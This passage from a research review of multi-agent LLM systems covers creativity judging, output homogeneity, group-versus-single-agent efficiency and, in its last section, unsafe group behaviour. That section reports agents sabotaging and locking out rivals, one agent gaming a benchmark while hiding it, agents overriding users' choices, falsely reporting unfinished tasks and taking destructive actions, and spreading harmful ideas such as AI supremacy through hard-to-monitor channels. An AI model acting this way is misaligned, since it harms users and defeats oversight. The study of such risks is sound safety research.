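Human judges are the usual standard for quality, but they often disagree about fiction. Agreement among Huot and colleagues' judges was 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single reader's opinion is therefore weak evidence. Collecting many opinions is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge.

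Huot and colleagues compared such a judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the people. When they reversed the order of two stories, it chose the same one 90% of the time. Its ratings correlated with the people's at 0.62 for whole systems but only 0.41 for individual comparisons. It also hardly distinguished between the human stories and those of the nine agents, although people saw a clear gap. We can't use an automatic judge that misses this gap to determine when a society writes as well as a person.

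Agreement with a judge's comments is not enough to validate the judge either. Ho and colleagues read samples of their AI editors' criticisms and agreed with 85% of Haiku's and 82.5% of GPT-5.4 mini's. But this check doesn't reveal faults the editors missed, or whether readers would prefer the story with fewer criticisms. *CreAgentive* (2025), which describes another group of story-writing agents, reports chapter scores very close to an average of 8.27 as a sign of consistent quality, but a judge that gives almost everything an eight would produce the same pattern.

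In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people rated each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Automatic ratings matched the people's average less well when the answers were of similar quality or when the people disagreed. This is partly expected, since any correlation weakens when the things being compared hardly differ. The weaker match still matters for societies of agents, where the critic's job is to choose among several good but different drafts.

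Novelty is easier to compute than quality if there is something to compare the work with. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compared short science-fiction stories with 1,003 classic novels in several ways. One uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity between two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common. A sentence's novelty is 1 minus its cosine similarity to the closest passage in the novels.

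A second measure compares how often words occur in the story and in the novels. It sums p(x)·log(p(x)/q(x)) over all words, where p(x) is the share of word x in the story and q(x) is its share in the novels. A word that makes up 2% of the story and 0.5% of the novels adds about 0.03. A third measure averages −log p over the story's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token it chose. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a value of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a value of 3.

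Gibberish would score very high on all three measures. Saunders and Gero avoided this problem by penalizing too much novelty, while Li and colleagues paired their measures with quality scores from GPT-4o. The choice of comparison also matters, because a story can be quite unlike any classic novel and still be nearly identical to what every other agent has just written.

### The same story again

This happened in Anthropic's writers' workshop of August 2026, in which agents wrote short fiction and criticised each other's work. Nobody gave them a subject, but in several runs, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to each build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, yet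 those with similar projects ran into the same failures. The likely cause is the agents' similarity, as with the 18 agents that chose the same branch name.

Agents built on different models also produce similar work. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, of which they describe 25 in detail. The average cosine similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same one, word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

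The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the answers, most fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and these had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Two people writing about time will use some of the same words even if their ideas differ, so a better baseline is answers to the same request that express different ideas. Such pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The answers are still more alike than they would be if they expressed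 different ideas, but they exceed 0.8 only two or three times as often.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the two groups. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer comparisons. In the original answers available to them, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. This correction hardly makes the models look more inventive, since one dominant comparison means less variety than two. But time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tested, so the models are usually less repetitive than this example suggests.

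Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. Rivers are among the oldest metaphors for time, and a group of human writers might well overuse them too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but suspected that most respondents had used a language model.

### Loops of images and captions

Small preferences can add up when agents pass work back and forth. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a text, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the text for the next picture. The researchers started with 100 texts chosen to be as different as possible. They ran each text for 100 rounds at each of seven temperature settings, which control how random the wording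 is, making 700 runs.

One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. The pictures soon showed people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room without the prime minister. Other runs ended with lighthouses in storms, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups and called the results "visual elevator music". Temperature affected how much the descriptions changed from one round to the next, but had little effect on the kinds of scenes they ended with.

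They then tried all 16 combinations of four image generators and four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed per round, and the choice of image generator for only 0.2%. This makes sense, because anything the description leaves out will be missing from the next picture.

The drift is clear, but the number 12 is less certain. The sorting method always produces groups, and when the researchers applied it to one temperature at a time, the best number was between 14 and 20. Some groups are very broad, such as natural landscapes and animals. The design also encouraged drift, because the instruction to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms" favors dramatic descriptions and nothing in the loop compared the picture with the original text. T2I-Copilot's critic makes that comparison in every round, so its loop should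 be much less likely to drop the prime minister from the picture.

Loops with other models also settle quickly. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), the similarity between one picture and the next was mostly above 0.75 from the second round on. Each loop had stopped changing much, but loops with different starting points could still have settled on different pictures. Psychologists have known since the 1930s that stories drift in a similar way when passed from person to person, becoming simpler and closer to what the tellers expect.

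### Ways to get more variety

Mixing models adds some variety. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of 1,250 answers and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if every model answered in the same way, and from one if each had a style entirely its own. The models therefore differ, but adding a second one is unlikely to double the variety. Image models also seem to differ. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), GPT-Image-2 kept drawing rings and hearts for marriage, and open arms or released birds for freedom, while other models showed these ideas in other ways. Those examples come from only three pictures per idea.

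Changing the prompt takes fewer resources. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it. The answers became far more varied by the embedding measures. Among the answers that the labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

However, the number of different ideas barely rose. Schaeffer and colleagues measured it with the effective number, which accounts for some ideas being much more common than others. It is e raised to the power −Σp·log p, where p is each idea's share of the answers. Four equally common ideas have an effective number of 4, but if one has 85% of the answers and the others have 5% each, it is 1.8. The poet prompt raised the effective number from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, so much of the new variety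 may lie in the wording.

Personas can also give agents different tastes, which brings them closer to Saunders and Gero's curious agents. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) uses personas in a new version of Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Models that can see images replace the people, and each is prompted with a trait, such as liking the texture of overlapping bird feathers or behaving like a plumber looking for leaks. These traits affect which images an agent selects, whereas a profession such as dentist gives it little reason to prefer one picture to another.

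Agents may also stay more distinct if they see less of each other's work. Li and colleagues had three agents with different personas each write a story and comment on the others' first drafts. The agents then revised alone, without seeing the others' revisions. Using a small model from 2024, this method produced stories that GPT-4o rated 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.5 for a single agent and 3.8 for a group that kept reading each other's drafts. On the embedding measure of novelty, private revision scored 0.441, the single agent 0.345 and the group that kept sharing drafts 0.435, so hiding the revisions added little to the gain over a single agent. The measure compares stories only with old novels, so it doesn't test whether the three agents' stories differed more from one another. Nine students rated stories from the private-revision method but none from the other methods, so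 the comparison between methods relies on automatic scores.

Giving each agent different material to work from seems a more direct remedy, though it probably helps only if the agents keep going back to that material, as they can with a scratchpad or a list of facts. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to behave less alike than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories. But Hintze and colleagues made their 100 starting texts as varied as they could, and the variety didn't last.

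People can add variety by choosing what to develop further. Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, once started from another user's picture of an alien face and ended up with a car, because the eyes had begun to look like wheels. A critic looking for better alien faces would have discarded that picture. The people who rated answers for Jiang and colleagues often disagreed about which of two answers was better, so several people choosing separately would probably keep a wider range than one automatic judge. Hintze and colleagues recommend continued human involvement, but they ran their loops without it. Rerunning those loops with a person choosing among several pictures in each round would show whether human choice is enough to keep them from ending in pictures of lighthouses.

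## What a society adds over a single agent

A society of agents nearly always uses more tokens than a single agent. If it also gets a better result, the improvement may come from the way the agents work together or just from the extra work, which one agent could have done alone. Researchers separate the two by comparing groups with single agents that have the same token budget.

### Five designs on six kinds of task

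Kim, Gu and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind, first released in December 2025. They tested a single agent against independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid groups of up to four agents. The agents ran on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all had the same tools and instructions. One model was no longer available for two of the six tasks, which left 260 configurations. The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate when a group did the work.

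| Task | One agent | Change with a group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent), −19.2% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

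The financial questions were well suited to being divided among agents. A single agent searched for news about a merger, then turned to company filings, and covered neither in much depth. In a centralised group, one agent handled news and regulation, another handled the filings, and a third handled the effects on the business. The orchestrator combined their findings, and the success rate rose to 63.1%.

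Crafting is a sequence of steps that depend on one another. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised group had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the work of a third agent was necessary, and the messages used up effort the group needed for the task.

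Independent groups came last on five of the six tasks. The system joined their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote, so these results provide little evidence about majority voting.

### The 45% threshold

Kim, Gu and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. It suggests that adding agents starts to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A plausible explanation is that a good agent leaves less room for improvement, but coordinating a group takes just as much work.

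The table fits this only loosely. Every kind of group did worse than a single agent on two of the three tasks above the threshold, but one decentralised design still helped on the third, office work. Below the threshold, only financial analysis improved a lot. Chance may also contribute, because a lucky result for the single agent raises the score the group has to beat. On the software and command-line tasks, each configuration attempted only 20 problems, and the margin of error was about 20 percentage points either way.

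The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the researchers suggest. They call it their most robust finding, but the part of the formula that produces it did not hold up when they accounted for the results coming from only six tasks. The link between a single agent's success and success in general did hold up, but it mainly shows that some tasks are easier for everyone.

In cross-validation, which tests a formula on results left out of the fitting, the formula explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates. It still picked the best of the five designs in 87% of the left-out cases, compared with 54% for a formula that used only the model's ability and 20% for random guessing. Ranking designs is easier than predicting their scores, since a formula can be wrong about all five scores by the same amount and still put them in the right order. The left-out cases came from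 the same six tasks as the results used for fitting. When the researchers held back a whole task, the formula predicted its success rates poorly, so developers can't count on 87% for a new kind of task.

### What a seventeenfold error means

The study reports error amplification of 17.2 in independent groups, 7.8 in decentralised ones, 5.1 in hybrids and 4.4 in centralised groups, where an orchestrator checks the work before combining it. These figures are estimates, from the agents' records, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. A single agent failed at about half of the tasks, so independent groups could not have failed 17 times as often. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The extra-work measure also did not significantly predict success by itself once the formula included the other factors.

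A central checker seems to catch some mistakes. Single agents overlooked something they had already established in 15.8 to 25.2% of cases, depending on the model or task. Independent groups did so in 24.1% of cases and centralised groups in 8.3%.

The single agents and the groups may not have had equal budgets. Kim, Gu and colleagues describe the budgets as matched by number of steps in one place and by tokens in another. They also report 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised groups. The two had almost the same average success rate, so the groups must have used about three times as many tokens. Extra tokens may therefore explain part of the gain in financial analysis, and the groups' losses on other tasks look worse because they happened despite the extra tokens.

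### Equal amounts of thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly. They limited thinking tokens, which a model writes before it answers, and divided a single agent's limit among the members of each group. Four models answered questions that required linking several facts, both alone and in five kinds of group, including a debate, a chain of agents that each took one step, and a team with roles such as sceptic and fact extractor.

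With 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8%, while debate, usually the strongest group design, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000, the scores were 42.6% and 42.0%. Groups had a clear advantage only with 100 tokens, when a single agent had too few tokens to reason at all. The comparison doesn't count the tokens that agents read, which favours the groups because their members have to read one another's work.

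Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a group's members write after reading C. The data processing inequality states that

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages made from C cannot reveal more about the answer than C itself. An agent with access to C could always write the same messages and then decide as the group would, so in principle it can do at least as well.

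The theorem assumes that the agent makes perfect use of what it reads, and real models do not. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing part of the text with random words. With 30% replaced, the single agent still did better than the chain of workers, but with 70% replaced, the chain did clearly better. Splitting the reasoning into steps apparently helped the chain separate useful text from nonsense. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead. The inequality also covers only information and leaves out the computation needed to use it. The statement of a mathematics problem determines the answer, but a model may need a lot of work to find it, and a discussion is one way to do that work.

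### How many wins survive

A group can look better only because researchers compared it with one quick answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule to avoid this. Researchers can claim that communication helped only if the alternative without communication had at least as many resources as the group. They can claim that it did not help only if the alternative did as well or better with no more resources. A vote among separate answers counts as an alternative without communication, since one agent can produce those answers by running several times.

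Counting answers alone makes debate look cheaper than it is. If K agents debate for T rounds and read one another's latest answers, they use as many tokens as

k = KT + f(T − 1)K(K − 1)

separate answers, where f is the share of tokens in a separate attempt that the agent writes rather than reads. Five agents who debate for three rounds write 15 answers, but if f is 0.2, a fair comparison is a vote among 23.

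Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these ideas to 516 group configurations from nine studies, including those by Kim, Gu and colleagues, Tran and Kiela, and Choi and colleagues. In 123 cases, a group beat a single quick answer and the study also reported a stronger comparison using several answers. In 53 of those cases, the group no longer won against the stronger comparison. Across all the comparisons with several answers or a matched budget, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and were ahead about a quarter of the time.

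This average probably exaggerates how badly groups do in general. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and one study supplied more than a third of the configurations. Most of the tests also used questions that a single agent can read in full, so the members had little to tell one another.

### Effective team size

Because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, a group's effective team size is smaller than its actual size. To calculate it, suppose each agent makes an estimate with variance v, and the correlation between any two estimates is r. The average of N such estimates has variance v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, whereas the average of M independent ones has variance v/M. Setting the two equal gives

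M = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

M is the effective team size. Survey statisticians use the same formula because people from one household or village tend to give similar answers.

| Agents | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Thirty agents with a correlation (r) of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents, and adding more cannot raise that number above 1/r, or 1.25.

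The correlation can change as a group grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) models this as r = cN^(−β), where r is the correlation and N is the number of agents. If β is 0, the correlation stays at c and the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who reported in 1913 that people working together each contribute less than they would alone.

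Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted this law to 44 combinations of models, tasks and ways of interacting, in groups of up to 30 agents. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Results from groups of two, three and five agents predicted the effective size of larger groups with average errors of 5 to 12%. When copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated, the ceiling on effective size was about 1.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on hard arithmetic problems.

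A group with a low effective size can still be very accurate, because the main measure is how varied the answers are, and agents that are all correct give identical answers. This partly explains why the ceiling was lower for stronger models. Qwen3-8B scored 87.2% alone on one set of questions when it reasoned at length. Five copies of it had an effective size of only 1.02 after a debate, so four of the five added almost nothing.

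### Debate with irrelevant answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna also wanted to know whether debaters learn from one another or just benefit from a second look at the question. They compared three conditions:

1. In a debate, each agent saw the other members' previous answers.
2. In self-correction, it saw its own previous answer instead.
3. In the placebo condition, it saw answers of similar length to completely different questions.

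Alone, Qwen2.5-7B got about 10% of the arithmetic problems right. Self-correction followed by a vote raised this by 18.2 percentage points, and debate raised it by 16.4. On all three sets of questions, the difference between the two methods was statistically within five points. The agents apparently gained from trying again but little from the content of other agents' answers, much as Choi and colleagues' martingale result would predict. Debate also needed 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens per effective agent.

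The placebo answers left about as much variety in the group as self-correction did. On the arithmetic problems, a group of 30 agents had an effective size of about 6 in both conditions, compared with 1.8 for debate. But some of that variety came from wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how correlated the agents were in being right, every condition had a ceiling. On multiple-choice questions, the answers were nearly identical before the agents had read anything from each other, so the similarity did not originate in debate.

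### Mixing models

If agents agree too much because they are copies of one model, mixing different models should help. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that groups with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents had higher ceilings than groups of Qwen alone. The ceiling was 1.9 instead of 1.2 on one set of multiple-choice questions, 1.8 instead of 1.2 on a second set, and 2.9 instead of 1.8 on arithmetic. But comparing with Qwen makes mixing look more useful, because Qwen's copies agreed with each other more than the other models' copies did. On the second set of multiple-choice questions, mixing did no better than using Llama alone, which also had a ceiling of 1.8.

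Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report larger benefits in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. Two agents with different models and different personas scored 67.7% by voting, compared with 65.3% for 16 identical agents. It took eight agents to match the 16 identical ones when only the personas differed, and four when only the models differed.

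Yang and colleagues averaged the score for identical agents over their three models. A group of 16 copies of the best model might have done better than the mixed pair, and that comparison would be more useful to a developer who can choose the model. Yang and colleagues also found that the kind of variety matters. Accuracy tended to be highest when agents reached the right answer by several different routes, so that separate lines of evidence supported the answer.

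Mixing models has had less effect when the models are stronger. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed groups on web research. Centralised groups that included weaker models scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below groups using only the strong model. Decentralised mixed groups gained 2 points, mostly because of the stronger member. Adding a different model improves a group only if the evidence it contributes outweighs its mistakes, which will often not be true of a much weaker model.

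### The best number of agents

The formula for effective team size gives one reason to keep groups small. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents have an effective size of 1.67, and adding five more raises it by only 0.15. Coordination overhead also increases as the group grows. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate from their results with small groups that ten agents would need about 157 turns for a task that takes a single agent seven.

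The best group size has varied between experiments. In Yang and colleagues' tests, groups of identical agents stopped improving at about four agents and mixed groups at about eight. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested groups of up to nine and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. Li, Gu and colleagues studied agents that take turns and found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not benefit from working in groups, whereas those with 70 billion or more often improved at first and then got worse as the group grew.

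Li, Gu and colleagues also warn against judging a group by its consistency. Some of their larger groups gave more stable answers than medium-sized ones because they were consistently wrong. A developer therefore needs to test a few sizes on problems with known answers, and the best size may differ between tasks and models.

### Looking for bugs together or apart

Most of these experiments use questions with one right answer, where a second agent that finds the same answer is redundant. Searching for software flaws is different because there are many to find. In Anthropic's bug-finding test, the 45 agents with a shared forum found about 10 flaws per million tokens, while the separate agents found about 3, largely because only the agents with the forum were free to search beyond each project's core code.

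Measuring the forum's contribution would require a third set of agents that could search anywhere but not communicate. Copies of one model might well all start searching in the same places, which a forum can prevent.

Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so each method found flaws that the other missed. The group found 12 of the separate agents' 21 flaws, or 57%. If the roughly 133 flaws it found in the core code were also 57% of the total there, the core code had roughly 233. The true number is probably higher, because both methods used the same model and would tend to find the same easy flaws. With so many flaws left to find, additional agents could still be useful long after a group answering a single question would have stopped improving.

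The choice of model mattered more than how the agents were organised. With the same forum and instructions, agents running Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws and those running Mythos Preview found 266.

### When a society pays

A society of agents has to offer something that repeated attempts by one agent cannot. Suppose a single agent costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while a group costs $4 and succeeds 60% of the time. The same $4 would buy four attempts by the single agent. If those attempts fail independently and a test can recognise a good result, at least one will succeed 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), and the single agent is the better choice. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, four attempts still succeed only 40% of the time. The group then adds 0.2 successes for $3 more than a single attempt, which is worthwhile if a success is worth more than $15.

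A society can handle a job that is too large for one agent, provided that the parts don't depend much on one another. The parts of the financial questions were largely independent, but those of the Minecraft recipes were not. A rough test is how much each agent would have to know about the others' work. If each would have to read nearly all of it, a single agent can usually do the job for less.

A group can also help when its members have different information, because the data processing inequality supports using a single agent only if that agent can read everything the members read. But having different information is not enough. In a hidden-profile test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of a small Llama model chose among four candidates, with the decisive facts divided among them. They were right 18.2% of the time after a debate, compared with 1% for a vote at nearly the same cost.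 Random guessing would have scored 25%, and one agent with all the facts scored 92.5%. One agent should therefore read all the information when nothing prevents it from doing so.

A reliable outside check can make discussion worthwhile even among similar agents. If a round of debate corrects 30% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones, a group that starts at 80% accuracy falls to 78%. If a program tests every change proposed in the same debate and accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, the good changes add 5.4 percentage points (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9) and the bad ones subtract 1.6 (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2), so accuracy rises to 83.8%. Any comparison with a single agent should give that agent the same program, because it could also use the tests to improve its work.

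Speed can also justify using a group that wastes tokens. Moonshot's swarm reached a given score on a web search test at least three times as fast as a single agent, which may be worth paying for when someone is waiting for the answer. When a job can run overnight, speed is no reason to use a group, so a developer might as well start with one agent and add others only where it fails.

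## Conflict, contagion and unsafe group behaviour

Adding agents can also make a system less safe, even if each behaves well alone. Developers can test whether a single agent lies or helps with crimes, and train it until it rarely does. But they learn little from this about what the agent will do when other agents ignore its objections, undo its work or invite it to join an attack.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

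*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and at least one of them could have done better without any other doing worse. This definition covers both wars and fishing boats that empty a lake of fish. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game did.

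Agents that are each competent can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in America, and another to pull over to the left, as they do in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The models are old, but the two copies had learned different conventions, so better driving would not have solved the problem. A message between them might have solved it. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating, and newer models do merge more of one another's code.

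They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which may get worse as agents become more capable of pursuing their own goals. In a 2024 test that they cite, 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake, and even the best model avoided a collapse in only 54% of runs. Newer agents still have similar trouble. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does better if nobody does. Although the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

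Making each agent obedient does not prevent conflict. If two users want incompatible things, agents that serve them faithfully will clash.

### Three agents with contradictory orders

Anthropic set up such a clash after seeing similar behaviour among agents in real use. In each run, the researchers told three copies of one Claude model to translate the same Python program, each into a different language, such as Rust or TypeScript. Each agent had its own virtual machine, the program was on a fourth, and no agent knew at first that the others existed. A run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each model.

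With every model, the agents soon interpreted the others' changes as deliberate interference and began sabotaging one another. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down a rival's work, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Their instructions were to do an ordinary programming job and did not mention an opponent.

Anthropic sorted the endings into three kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Agents that made a truce often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of the 120) ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

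Anthropic concludes that cooperativeness is separate from other capabilities. Its main evidence is that agents running the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. In some runs, an agent won by force and then gave the others their access back. Greater skill had made the agents faster and more effective at sabotage, which can't be seen by counting how the runs ended.

The endings point the other way, since Mythos 5 made peace far more reliably than the weaker models. But all the models come from one company, and the newer ones differ in training as well as capability, so the experiment cannot show which caused the difference. A stronger test would compare equally capable models with different training in how to treat other agents. Until someone runs that test, a developer has no good reason to assume that the next, more capable model will also be more peaceful.

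Some of the truces also had problems. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language produced the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". The losers conceded gracefully and gave up on what their users had asked for. This was better than sabotage, but the agents had settled a disagreement that was for their users to settle. The users might have had reasons to prefer a slower language, such as a team that already knew it.

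The agents could use force only because they had enough administrative power to lock each other out. A developer can remove that option by withholding the power, whatever the model's disposition. It would also help to tell agents at the start who else is working on the program, so that they don't mistake a colleague for an intruder.

### Ideas that spread from agent to agent

An agent can also change what its colleagues are trying to do. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested ideas that lead any agent that adopts them to pass them on. In their first setting, six agents shared a list of programming tasks. One was told to promote a belief and could only send messages to the others. The belief was either mostly benign, such as a love of whales, or harmful, such as the dominance of one country or of AI over people. Another language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions,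 keeping the versions that spread the belief best. An agent counted as infected only if it clearly argued for the belief in the notes it kept for itself.

The benign ideas spread more easily than the harmful ones. In one run, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 put aside their work and began writing software to translate sperm whale clicks. Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the idea of AI supremacy, whereas Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model adopted it. Gemini agents infected with a harmful idea often discussed converting or "purging" other agents that had not accepted it. They rarely did anything seriously harmful, and they sent commands to the system that hosted their machines in only one of 20 runs.

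These agents were in constant contact with the original source. In a second setting, agents met in pairs and lost their memory of the conversation afterwards, so an idea could survive only in the files they kept. If an infected agent meets k others and passes the idea to each with probability p, it infects pk of them on average, and the idea spreads through the population if pk is above one.

The probability of infection depended heavily on where an agent stored the idea. Each agent had a file describing its personality and goals, which the harness added to every prompt. For a set of ideas that each included a specific action, agents that stored the idea in this file infected 55% of those they met, so two meetings per agent were enough for it to spread (0.55 × 2 = 1.1). Agents that stored it elsewhere often overlooked it and infected only 17%, so they would have needed six meetings. Preventing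 agents from editing their personality files should therefore slow such ideas considerably, although it would also prevent useful changes.

Four of the actions that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested were harmful, ranging from leaving a cryptocurrency advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files. All four spread among both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash agents. Sonnet 4.6 agents were immune and warned the other agents. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku, so capability alone is a poor guide to resistance.

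Stopping the spread was surprisingly easy. A paragraph in an agent's personality file warning of self-spreading ideas made the agent almost completely immune, even when the researchers searched for new wording to get past it. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to clean up their own files. Agents with work to do also spread the ideas less, mainly because the work distracted them. In a local copy of Moltbook, ideas that relied on persuasion failed to spread, because agents trusted posts less than direct messages and other posts diluted the idea. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts, but none was very successful.

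Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, and this seems right for ideas that agents state openly. A warning works because the agent can recognise what it has been warned about. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied a way of spreading that gives an agent much less to recognise: subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another's tendencies from text that does not openly express them. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe how one agent can shift another's dispositions this way without either noticing. Anderson expects such influence to be much harder to filter or monitor. A person reading the messages would see nothing wrong, and a warning about persuasive ideas would probably not help.

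### Agents with real tools

Laboratory agents usually have only the tools an experiment needs. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory, a chat server and unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. Four ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

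The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches and described eleven cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information and damaged the systems they ran on. They also passed unsafe practices and defamatory claims to one another.

In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. After the researcher insisted and twice approved a drastic alternative, Ash reset its email program and lost access to its own mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. A person may notice the error by looking at the result, but another agent that receives only the report will build on it.

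These cases show that such failures can happen, but they don't measure how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and a single example was enough to establish one. They also let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, against the software's security advice. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used their ability to act on their own schedule. The study is therefore better evidence about agents that obey the wrong person than about groups that go wrong without outside pressure.

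### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

Groups can also go wrong when nobody is attacking them and all the members work for the same client. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 business tasks. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as consultants and had to write a proposal. The researchers based these ten on cases in which US regulators penalised companies, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. Another language model scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed the ethical principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

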